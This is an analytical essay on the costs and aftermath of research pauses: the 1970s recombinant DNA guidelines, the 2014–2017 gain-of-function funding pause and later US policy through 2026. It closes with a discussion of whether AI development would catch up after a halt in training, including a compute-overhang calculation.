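Scientists' views of the risk changed most in 1977, less than a year after NIH issued the guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. After experimenting with K-12, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, concluded in a letter to Fredrickson that using the strain to carry foreign DNA posed no danger to people. In June, infectious disease experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Then an unpublished report described experiments in which DNA from higher and lower organisms recombined naturally, which suggested that the laboratory technique was less novel than people had assumed.

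The first two pieces of evidence are directly relevant to safety, at least for work in *E. coli* K-12. The third is weaker, because a combination of genes that can arise in nature may still be harmful, and a laboratory can make far more of it.

NIH's committee proposed lower containment for most experiments in September 1977, three months after the Falmouth meeting. The new rules appeared 15 months later, on 22 December 1978, after a public hearing, a second proposal, another hearing and more than 170 letters. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, had taken a close interest and wanted the public to have more say. The revision loosened containment for almost every experiment and let local biosafety committees approve projects. It also required a fifth of each local committee's members to come from outside the institution.

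Maxine Singer, who had been among the first to urge caution, was complaining by early 1979 that NIH wasn't relaxing the rules fast enough. Walters thinks the original guidelines did more harm by lacking a clear procedure for changing them than by being strict. Any proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. The 1978 revision fixed this by allowing NIH to change single provisions after public notice, and later changes came faster. By about 1982, he writes, only vestiges of central oversight remained, and NIH had handed those to local institutions.

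Susan Wright's history, *Molecular Politics*, calls the process from 1979 a "dismantling" of the NIH controls. The Office of Technology Assessment describes it more favourably, as an adjustment to new knowledge, though it was unsure whether ending central monitoring would weaken the incentive to comply. The dates support the second account for the first revision, because the Falmouth conclusions came before NIH's proposal, but they don't rule out pressure. Scientists were lobbying Congress hard in 1977 and circulated reassuring reports, some still in draft, as soon as they could get them. By 1980 and 1981, some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee they had asked for and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee but relaxed the rules further.

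### Did the pause cost years?

James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, soon turned against the restrictions. He and other critics argued that they had set biology back years without making anyone safer. Walters, who defends the restrictions, estimates the loss at "2 or 3 years at the most" and considers it partly justified, given what anyone could know in 1975. He doesn't show how he arrived at the figure, so it is an informed guess, and he had helped run the system he was judging.

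The dates allow a rough check of Walters's figure. Work on genes from harmless bacteria did not have to wait, while work on mixed mammal or bird DNA waited nearly two years and work on tumour viruses at least three. The figure therefore fits the groups that waited longest, apart from some of the virologists, but is probably too high as an average for the field. Critics could fairly answer that an average understates the harm, because the delayed work included the study of how genes operate in mammals, the technique's main attraction for many biologists.

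That study also depended on other inventions. One group published a cloned antibody gene from a mouse embryo in August 1977. Cloning had been possible in principle since 1974, so the pause can't have delayed this result by more than about three years. But fast methods of reading DNA sequences date from 1977, and without them a biologist who had cloned a mouse gene in 1975 would have learned much less from it. The pause therefore probably set this kind of work back by much less than three years.

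Recombinant DNA also took up administrative time that a count of experiments would not include. Fredrickson estimated that it occupied at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978, when he was also responsible for running the rest of NIH. Still, the National Library of Medicine credits the common rules with helping research move safely forward after a brief slowdown.

Defenders of the pause also say that self-restraint saved biology from harsher laws, but this is only half convincing. Congress came closest to legislating in 1977, after both the pause and the guidelines, partly because the guidelines bound only NIH-supported research. That March, a committee of federal agencies under Fredrickson concluded that existing law could not cover all other research and recommended a new statute. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over several years. Scientists' own warnings had also alerted the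 public in the first place. Fredrickson (1991) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that by restricting themselves voluntarily, scientists had "jeopardized the freedom" that their work depended on.

The guidelines probably helped to avert a law once the bills began to fail. By the end of 1977, scientists' lobbying and new evidence on risk had made legislation seem much less urgent. In June 1978 six senators accepted that a law would probably not pass and asked Califano to repair the guideline system using the powers he already had. Without that system, the senators might have pressed on with a statute, which would have been much harder to relax in 1980 than guidelines. However, the fear of such a law came partly from the same scientists who had asked for the guidelines.

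No comparison can settle how fast the field would have grown without the pause. Walters notes that several industrialised countries relaxed their policies roughly in parallel with the United States, so there is no obvious unrestricted country to use as a control. A rough substitute is a different technique that no one proposed to pause. In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein, working in England, published a way to produce unlimited amounts of a single antibody. Biologists took up the method in the same years as gene cloning, often in the same institutions. The first drug made that way won American approval in 1986, 11 years after the invention, compared with nine and a half years for recombinant insulin. Insulin had an easier path to approval because doctors had prescribed it for decades and knew what it did, while the antibody was a new kind of treatment. The comparison can't rule out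 that the pause caused some delay, but it makes a delay of many years in reaching patients less plausible.

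## The gain-of-function funding pause of 2014–2017 and what followed

Influenza researchers halted some of their own work almost three years before the US government stopped paying for it. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. NIH had funded the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) describes a debate over the security risk of publishing the results, and over whether the work should have been done at all when the virus might escape by accident.

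On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other scientists announced a 60-day halt to research on making H5N1 more transmissible. They ended it just over a year later, on 23 January 2013, but asked colleagues working in the United States or with US funding to wait until the US government had set its conditions. Other researchers could restart at once. Those asked to wait learned the terms on which they could apply for funding about four weeks later, when the US health department issued a framework for deciding which proposals of this kind to fund.

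The halt covered experiments, so journals could still publish finished ones. *Nature* and *Science* published the two ferret studies in May and June 2012, while it was in force. A Chinese team published a comparable paper on H5N1 in May 2013, just over three months after the restart. Few teams could plan, run and publish a study that fast, so the Chinese team had probably done much of the work earlier. Fouchier's group published a follow-up in April 2014, 15 months after the restart, closer to the time a new study takes.

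Funding applications are a better sign of how soon plans revived. According to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), two projects on how bird flu viruses spread passed NIH's peer review in 2013. One concerned H7N9, a strain that began infecting people in China that spring. NIH had therefore judged similar new work worth funding within a year of the restart. The next pause, in 2014, stopped both projects.

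Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute and supported the research, wrote in November 2012 that the time spent debating it could "delay or even immobilize" important experiments. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that a formal assessment came only after the controversy.

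### What the October 2014 pause covered

The accidents that led to the 2014 pause did not involve gain-of-function experiments. Grens recalls in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* that federal staff had come into contact with anthrax and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage facility. Another government laboratory had mishandled bird flu virus. If federal laboratories could make such mistakes, a laboratory holding an enhanced virus might too.

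The pause applied to projects that officials could "reasonably" anticipate would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. Researchers found the wording confusing. Scientific American reported in 2014 that Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, thought it hard to say how much deliberate mutation would bring a project under the pause, since viruses mutate all the time. The government left funding officers and researchers to decide whether the pause covered each grant.

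The funding pause was less restrictive than a ban, such as the one Florida passed on gain-of-function research in 2023, because researchers could still legally do the work with money from other funders. Agency heads could also let a project continue if they found it "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains.

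According to the same history, the pause bound every federal agency, although only the health department had funded the projects that raised the concern. A virologist who lost NIH money therefore could not ask the Defense Department for it. The pause also affected some work abroad, where an American law against the experiments would have had no effect. In the Netherlands, Fouchier had to put on hold studies of H5 and H7 bird flu that the NIH had approved before the pause began.

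### How many projects stopped

Francis Collins, the NIH director, told reporters in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 later received money through case-by-case exemptions (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). The Congressional Research Service counts 18 projects and 7 exemptions, which also leaves 11 projects without an exemption. It describes 18 as the number initially affected, so the two counts may come from different dates.

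Eleven projects stopped for 38 months amount to about 35 project-years. Using Collins's total, and the formula for a partial halt, the deficit is

$$D = s\,b\,H = \frac{11}{21} \times b \times \frac{38}{12} \approx 1.7\,b$$

where $b$ is a year's work on all 21 projects. The pause therefore cost about 20 months of their combined work, if the projects were equally large and the exempted ones lost no time.

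Neither condition can hold exactly. The exempted projects lost at least the weeks or months that officials took to decide. Some of the other 11 would have ended before December 2017 even without the pause, which makes 35 project-years too high. But the figure leaves out projects that scientists never proposed because they knew the government would not fund them, and nobody counted those.

Stopping a project did not always idle the laboratory. ASPR says that NIH redirected the money for the two bird flu projects of 2013 to other research within the same awards. This would have helped the laboratories keep their staff and equipment in use, much as digging tunnels for research on test detection kept crews employed in Nevada. Losing even one experienced team would have noticeably reduced the field's ability to restart, because, according to Collins, only a very few places had the containment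 needed for the riskiest work.

Officials may also have interpreted "urgently" loosely. If they applied that test to every exemption, they judged nearly half of the projects urgent. Perhaps the wording of the pause covered much work that few people considered dangerous.

### How the P3CO review worked

P3CO stands for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. When the health department introduced the review on 19 December 2017, it also replaced the narrower H5N1 framework of 2013. An application went through these steps:

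1. A panel of scientists scored it for merit. If they noticed that it might involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, an NIH officer recorded this in a note, which did not affect the score.
2. NIH staff checked every application they were thinking of funding against the definition.
3. NIH sent any that fitted to the health department, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
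4. A committee from several disciplines judged the proposal.
5. The committee told NIH that the work was acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable if the scientists changed some experiments or added safeguards.
6. NIH decided whether to pay, and reported its decision to the department and to the White House science office.

In the fourth step, the committee asked whether the science was sound and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic. It also asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. The investigators and their institution had to show that they could do the work safely and would communicate the results responsibly. The committee also considered ethics and whether federal oversight would continue during the project.

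Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected in 2017 that nothing explicitly required the benefits to outweigh the risks. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the review "a small step forward" but disliked the test of whether a safer method could answer the same question. Some questions, such as whether a particular natural strain could become highly contagious, can't be answered by any safe experiment, so dangerous proposals to study them pass the test. Lipsitch thought a proper review would refuse such work altogether, and he wanted the limits to cover privately funded research too.

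Collins, who supported the research, didn't think the new policy changed much. NIH had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function studies during the pause, and he described the review as a way of "regularizing the process". His account fits the exempted projects well but not the other 11, which had no prospect of funding until the pause ended after three years.

The review could cover any pathogen, including viruses the pause had left out, but only if the enhanced pathogen was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Under the pause, it was enough for a virus to become either more harmful or easier to spread in mammals, not necessarily humans. A project expected to make a MERS virus more harmful to mice, with no reason to think it would spread easily among people, therefore fell under the pause but not the review.

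### Two approvals and two refusals

The P3CO committee has reviewed four projects since 2017. ASPR's record gives these outcomes:

| Referred | Project | Committee's view of the enhanced-pathogen work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019, and its support has since ended |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019, and its support ended in August 2020 |
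| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH paid for the rest of the project until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not made public | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of it |

The two projects referred in 2018 were the ones that had passed peer review in 2013. NIH released their money in 2019, but ASPR does not give the month. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, so the resumption lag was between 12 months and a little over 24. The enhanced-virus part of these projects went without new money for 50 to 62 months from the start of the pause. After funding resumed, the bird flu project whose support ended in August 2020 had federal money for this work for at most 20 months, and perhaps only eight.

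The Congressional Research Service gave a different account in January 2022. It reported that the committee had approved all three projects reviewed by then, that the 2019 project later shifted to methods that did not need enhanced pathogens, and that both earlier projects ended in 2019. ASPR's account is probably better, because ASPR is part of the department that ran the review and its account gives the month one grant ended. The two versions of the 2019 case may describe the same negotiation, in which reviewers objected to part of a plan and the scientists dropped that part. On either account, nobody used NIH money for the enhanced-pathogen work in that project.

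The 21 projects met the pause's definition, while the two that restarted met the review's narrower one, so dividing two by 21 would give a misleading rebound ratio of about 0.1. Of the 11 projects that never got an exemption, nine do not appear among those referred in 2018. Some may have fallen outside the new definition, and their scientists could have resumed work as soon as NIH released new money, without waiting for the department. Others may have expired, or their scientists may have removed the contentious experiments.

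The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many scientists withdrew proposals after NIH referred them for review. That count would help show how much work the review discouraged, beyond the two projects it refused. As with recombinant DNA, the wait depended on the kind of experiment. The two bird flu projects waited one to two years after the pause ended, while milder work could have had almost no wait.

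### Looking for the pause in published papers

A list of approved projects leaves out work with other funders, so publications might seem a better measure. The largest search of publications is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), by Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They trained software to recognise abstracts about changing what a pathogen can do, and estimated that about 7,000 such papers appeared between 2000 and mid-2022. About 53% had contributors at American institutions and about 21% had contributors at Chinese institutions.

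Schuerger and colleagues published no yearly counts, so their figures cannot show whether research fell during the pause. They also searched for a much wider range of research than the pause covered. Their total includes experiments that weakened a pathogen, often to make a vaccine, and these outnumbered the experiments that strengthened one by nearly two to one. Almost a third of the papers dealt with bacteria. Only 2% involved infecting ferrets, the animals used in the H5N1 studies, which would be about 140 papers in 22 years.

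The software was also imprecise. Experts who read a sample of the papers it selected found that 58% fitted the definition, and an earlier check suggested that it found about 80% of the relevant papers. Errors of that size could easily hide the effect of the pause. The worldwide average is about 310 papers a year. If each of the 11 stopped projects would have produced two papers a year, the annual total would have dropped by 7%, and the drop would have lagged the pause because papers take time to appear.

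Even a yearly count of papers on only influenza, SARS and MERS would be hard to interpret. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* compared research on SARS and MERS with research on seven other viral diseases, and found that publication rates fell most sharply once an epidemic was over. Many researchers study an outbreak briefly and then move on. A fall in MERS papers after 2014 might therefore have little to do with American funding. The COVID-19 pandemic then began within about a year of NIH's first approvals, and it prompted so much coronavirus research that the count would not show any recovery from the pause.

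Comparing countries would help, because outbreaks attract researchers everywhere, while the pause mainly affected those with US funding. If American papers on the three groups of viruses fell in number relative to papers from elsewhere in 2015–18, and American papers on other viruses did not, the pause would be a likely cause. The comparison would still be imprecise, because about two-thirds of the papers CSET identified came from more than one institution, and Americans' most frequent foreign collaborators were Chinese.

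### Where researchers and money went

The evidence that virologists grew cautious is stronger than the evidence that they moved their work elsewhere. In interviews carried by the NZ Herald, nearly two dozen American virologists described a retreat from sensitive experiments across the profession. Some had stopped proposing such work because research plans got stuck in long, opaque government reviews. One said university administrators had asked him to take his name off a study with colleagues in China. The same article reported that US development officials, under pressure from two leading Republican senators, had cancelled a $125 million project that collected viruses from animals in several parts of the world.

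The interviews are weak evidence about what the 2014 pause did, because they date from after the pandemic, when the possibility of a laboratory accident in Wuhan had made the subject politically dangerous. Virologists who had trouble with reviewers were also more likely to have something to tell a reporter. Still, the complaint about long reviews fits the two bird flu projects, whose scientists waited at least a year after the pause ended. A young researcher choosing a topic might reasonably prefer one where a grant arrives in months.

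CSET approached scientists directly in the autumn of 2022, but only 14, about 4%, responded. They complained of uninformed regulators and unclear definitions, but 14 responses are too few to show how many scientists changed their research.

There is also no count of projects that moved to private or foreign funders. CSET's figure of 21% for China's share is an average over 22 years, so it can't show whether the share rose when American money stopped. Projects could in principle have moved, because the pause left the work legal and other countries had suitable laboratories. But Fouchier, who already worked outside the United States, waited for American money to fund his paused proposals and hoped to resubmit them in December 2017. His case suggests that an NIH grant was not easy to replace.

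US funding for biomedical research abroad has since become harder to get. NIH made an average of 2,040 grants a year to projects with foreign components in 2022–24, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*, and the average for 2025 and 2026 was 38% lower. Most of this research had nothing to do with dangerous viruses, but virologists now have less chance of sharing a US grant with a laboratory overseas.

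### Whether risky work escaped review

Critics have argued for years that the limits missed the research that mattered most. Their main example is a study of bat coronaviruses that NIH funded through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics say officials should have stopped the study under the 2014 pause and later sent it to the P3CO committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH says the study met neither the criteria for the pause nor those for P3CO review.

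The disagreement is partly about what "gain of function" means. Virologists use the term for a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk, and Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes that people still dispute whether it covers any of the Wuhan laboratory's work. Both rules also depended on what someone could reasonably anticipate before an experiment. Schuerger and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot predict whether a change will make a pathogen stronger or weaker. NIH could therefore have followed its criteria correctly and still funded an experiment with a dangerous result.

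Missing records make the case harder to settle. After the pandemic began, the Wuhan institute refused to cooperate with its American partner, and The Economist reports that investigators could not retrieve records of the NIH-funded research. Many experts accept that the pandemic might have started with a laboratory accident. The US National Intelligence Council thought a natural origin more likely, though with low confidence. Whether NIH applied its rules properly is a separate question from how the pandemic began.

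The review process gives critics a stronger argument than any single grant does. The committee saw only the projects NIH chose to refer, and NIH referred four, three of them in the first two years. Such research may have been that rare, or NIH staff, who had an interest in funding the projects they had selected, may have read the definition narrowly. An outside check of the applications NIH did not refer would have helped show which explanation was right, but the review's six steps did not include one.

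Another gap was probably less serious. By 2022 the health department appeared to be the only federal agency that had set up a review under the White House's guidance. Another agency could in theory have funded similar work without a review. But the health department had paid for all the projects that raised the original concern, so other agencies may have had little to review.

### Tighter rules and a second halt

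In March 2023 a federal advisory board on biosecurity proposed widening the review to more pathogens and removing exemptions for vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a new policy that combined the P3CO guidance with older rules on dual-use research, meaning research whose results someone could misuse. The policy was to take effect a year later.

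President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, directing agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and calling for a stricter policy. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such projects by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. NIH included collaborations that it did not fund, and told all grant holders to review their current research.

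This halt was broader than the one in 2014, which had only encouraged scientists with existing federal grants to stop. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the order would let the public "say 'no, don't take this risk.'" Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines for new restrictions had passed without a policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology.

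The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires review of any work that might become such research. It replaces the 2024 policy and the guidance behind P3CO.

| Rule | Pathogens | Result that brings a project under the rule | Consequence |
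|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harmful to mammals, or spreads better among them through the air | No new federal money without an exemption |
| P3CO review, 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Enhanced, and likely both to spread widely among people and to cause severe disease | Review by the health department |
| Policy of 2026 | Any biological agent or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment | Any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful | No federal money if the result is likely, and review if it is possible |

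The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal could lead to any of them. If it could, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and plan how to avoid the forbidden result. A single independent board for the whole government then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that work is not covered, which addresses the weakness in the P3CO referrals. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

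The P3CO committee could approve making an enhanced pathogen if it found the risk justified, whereas the new board can recommend a project only if it is satisfied the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. On a plain reading, the two bird flu projects that NIH funded in 2019 would be much less likely to win approval today, because research on how such viruses gain the ability to spread is close to what the policy forbids. There is some room to argue otherwise, because the policy forbids only work that could also seriously harm society, and under a footnote, officials are to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against that harm.

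The ASM, a microbiologists' society, argues that the policy covers such broad categories of research that stopping it all would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The U.S. Government answers that the policy does not forbid essential medical products or defences against bioterrorism. How much research the policy stops will depend on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences", a phrase at least as open to judgement as the wording that confused researchers in 2014.

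### What was still on hold in October 2026

The 2025 suspension was still in force in early October 2026, after 17 months. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will be lifted once agencies have issued guidance and set up the independent board. Counting from the policy's date of 20 July, the board is due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. Another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, until mid-January 2027. Universities also have until mid-January to create their own review committees.

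Scientists with suspended projects may have to wait until mid-April 2027 for the board's first recommendation, if a university finishes its preparations at the January deadline and the board takes its full 90 days. That would be about five months after a mid-November end to the suspension, and the research would have been stopped for nearly two years. Both estimates assume that the government keeps to its timetable, which it failed to do in 2025. The five-month lag would still be shorter than the 12 months or more that the two bird flu projects waited after December 2017.

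Only research that passes the review can resume. The ban on the forbidden category has no end date, although the White House must review the policy at least every four years. NIH is also replacing its rules on recombinant DNA, which are based on the 1976 guidelines. It is accepting comments until 19 October on a draft *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that would cover hazardous biological research more generally.

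The ban still applies only to federal money. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law, and it has asked a group of agencies to consider the options. But institutions that receive federal life science money must now report each year any such research they do with other funding. These reports could give officials their first systematic count of the research that a funding pause doesn't cover, at least at those institutions. Agencies may treat the details as confidential business information, so outsiders may never see the full count.

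## Whether AI development would catch up after a halt

People who oppose halting AI development often argue that developers would soon make up the lost ground. The argument concerns training runs, the computations that produce or improve AI models, and has five steps:

1. Governments or companies stop large training runs for a set time.
2. Chip makers keep improving their chips, and companies keep building data centres. Researchers may also find methods that get more out of each chip.
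3. The halt ends completely, on one date.
4. Developers now have much more computing power ("compute") than when they stopped, so their first new runs are far larger than their last old ones.
5. AI capabilities jump to the level they would have reached without the halt, or close to it.

During a halt, a gap called the overhang opens between what AI can do and what the available chips and methods would allow. Jeffrey Heninger explains in an AI Impacts essay why closing that gap in a jump might be worse than steady progress. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to one level of capability before the next arrived.

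*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would make it more likely that one or a few AI systems suddenly become far more capable than the rest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can go wrong. The AI Futures Project, a research group that has published several plans for slowing AI down, also warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress when the agreement ends.

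### The proposals it answers

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* names Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Some critics replied that labs would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. If so, the halt would have caused almost no delay, and labs would have had little to catch up on.

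Later proposals gave more detail on enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for preventing training runs above a set amount of compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), inspectors would count chips and audit data centres throughout the pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the plan's backers as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

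On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement did not call for an immediate halt.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work, but said pacing "does not mean halting model training". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and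 Google DeepMind backed him, but President Trump refused, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The overhang argument applies most directly to the 2023 letter and to Plan A, which both include a complete stop and a restart. It applies less to Amodei's proposal, because companies would keep training and the limits would never all end at once. Companies could still build an overhang if their compute grew much faster than the models they were allowed to train. AI companies paused some training in 2026, but only for weeks, so little overhang could accumulate.

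### Heninger's search for precedents

In late 2023 Heninger looked for other technologies that had done what the argument predicts. He got several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies, most of which track record performance.

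He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. If he found that pattern, he checked that something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the pause and that better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The land speed record came closest to catching up after a halt. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite reach the level projected from the 1920–40 trend before progress stopped again. Heninger adds that few people spent much money on the record. In a more important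 field, someone might have adopted the new technology earlier and avoided the sudden jump.

Two other cases failed Heninger's test. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then returned to its trend, but it stalled for a technical reason, as engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the next generation. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while other industries became more efficient, so brewing might have suddenly become cheaper after the ban. He found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in cost.

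He said he knew of no good examples. He thought that if the ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one, though he still considered an overhang plausible.

This evidence is weaker than the several hundred graphs make it look. Heninger does not report how many of them contained a pause with an outside cause, and only those could have shown catch-up. One partial recovery among 30 such pauses would be strong evidence that catch-up is rare, but one among three would be weak evidence. One reader who objected to his conclusion thought that pauses of any kind were extremely rare, which would put the number near the low end of that range.

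Heninger also gives reasons, which he calls speculative, to expect little catch-up after an AI halt. He claims that temporary bans tend to last and to leave rules behind, and the biological halts support this. He also argues that new technologies depend on hype. A ban would signal to investors that AI might not pay off soon, and they would move their money elsewhere. Researchers would leave more slowly than investors, but would also be slower to return.

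His third reason is that if AI companies bought fewer chips, chip makers would improve them more slowly, and there would be less to catch up with. AI is one of the largest markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, the chips that Google designed for AI. Jet engine makers, by contrast, did not depend on sales to racing drivers.

This last reason is persuasive for a ban on AI as a whole but weaker for a halt that covers only training. Companies also use chips to run finished models for paying customers (inference), so they would keep buying chips as long as those customers kept buying from them. Some defenders of the overhang argument add that factories can't meet all the demand for chips, so production might hardly fall even if companies wanted fewer.

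### The counterexamples readers offered

Readers who commented on the essay suggested several cases that Heninger had missed. The most promising was the interwar navies. A conference in Washington in 1921–22 nearly halted battleship building by the great powers, and the limits lapsed in 1936. The United States rapidly built warships during the Second World War. Its aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold by one reader's weighting, which counted a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Aircraft had improved between the wars, so the new ships carried much better planes than they would have in the 1920s.

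Heninger examined data on naval tonnage, which seemed to show catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the data mixed warships with support ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought that the size of a navy mostly reflects how threatened a country feels. A naval writer similarly argued that the United States would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, with or without a treaty. The war could therefore explain the whole increase, which makes the case hard to use as evidence of catch-up.

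Another reader pointed to AI's own history, in which better hardware had often let researchers quickly beat old records with methods too demanding for earlier machines. This evidence comes from the relevant technology and shows that new hardware can produce jumps, but none of them followed a halt, so it doesn't show how much of a lost year developers would recover. A different reader noted that an overhang doesn't require full catch-up. A technology can leap forward and still end up behind where it would have been, as the land speed record did.

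Heninger discusses Asilomar but neither nuclear testing nor gain-of-function research. The surge in nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 does not meet his criterion, although it resembles a counterexample because it followed a halt with a political cause. Rivalry and the fear of another ban explain the surge better than improved inputs do. Also, a count of tests measures activity, not the cost or performance shown in his graphs.

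The surge is better evidence against the broader claim that halted work always comes back slowly. An AI halt could also end with a rush of training runs that still left models behind the old trend. The gain-of-function pause supports Heninger's view, since the projects that needed P3CO review were slow to restart.

### A one-year halt in numbers

How much developers could recover depends on what accumulates while they aren't training. A simple calculation can show the range for a halt of exactly one year. It measures progress by "effective compute", the compute in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. It rests on six assumptions:

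- Compute (a past trend, extended): the compute available for training quadruples each year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a finding that the compute used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That growth reflects higher spending as well as better chips, so the calculation assumes that spending also keeps rising.
- Methods (an estimate, extended): better algorithms triple effective compute each year. This is an estimate by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI.
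- Capability (a simplification): it depends only on effective compute.
- Restart (a simplification): developers can use all their new compute in the first run, and the time the run takes doesn't matter.
- Scope (a simplification): the halt stops all training everywhere and ends completely.
- Afterwards (a guess): effective compute grows at its old rate.

In a normal year effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. If the last run before the halt has a size of 1, a run one year later would have had a size of 12 without the halt. Let $a$ be the size of the first run after the halt. The lasting delay is then

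$$\text{delay} = 12 \text{ months} \times \frac{\ln(12/a)}{\ln 12}$$

| What accumulates | First run after the halt | Size without the halt | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12 | 12 months |
| Chips | 4 | 12 | 5.3 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 12 | 12 | None |

If chips don't accumulate and algorithms don't improve during a one-year halt, developers resume where they stopped and stay a year behind. If only chips accumulate, developers make up 6.7 months as soon as the halt ends and never recover the rest. If algorithms also improve at their usual pace, a full year's progress arrives in one jump, as the overhang argument predicts. Even then, the world has older models during the halt than it would have had otherwise.

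In an intermediate case, where algorithms improved at half their usual pace (in logarithmic terms) alongside normal growth in chips, the delay would be 2.7 months. In another, if Heninger is right about demand and available compute only doubled while algorithms stood still, it would be 8.7 months.

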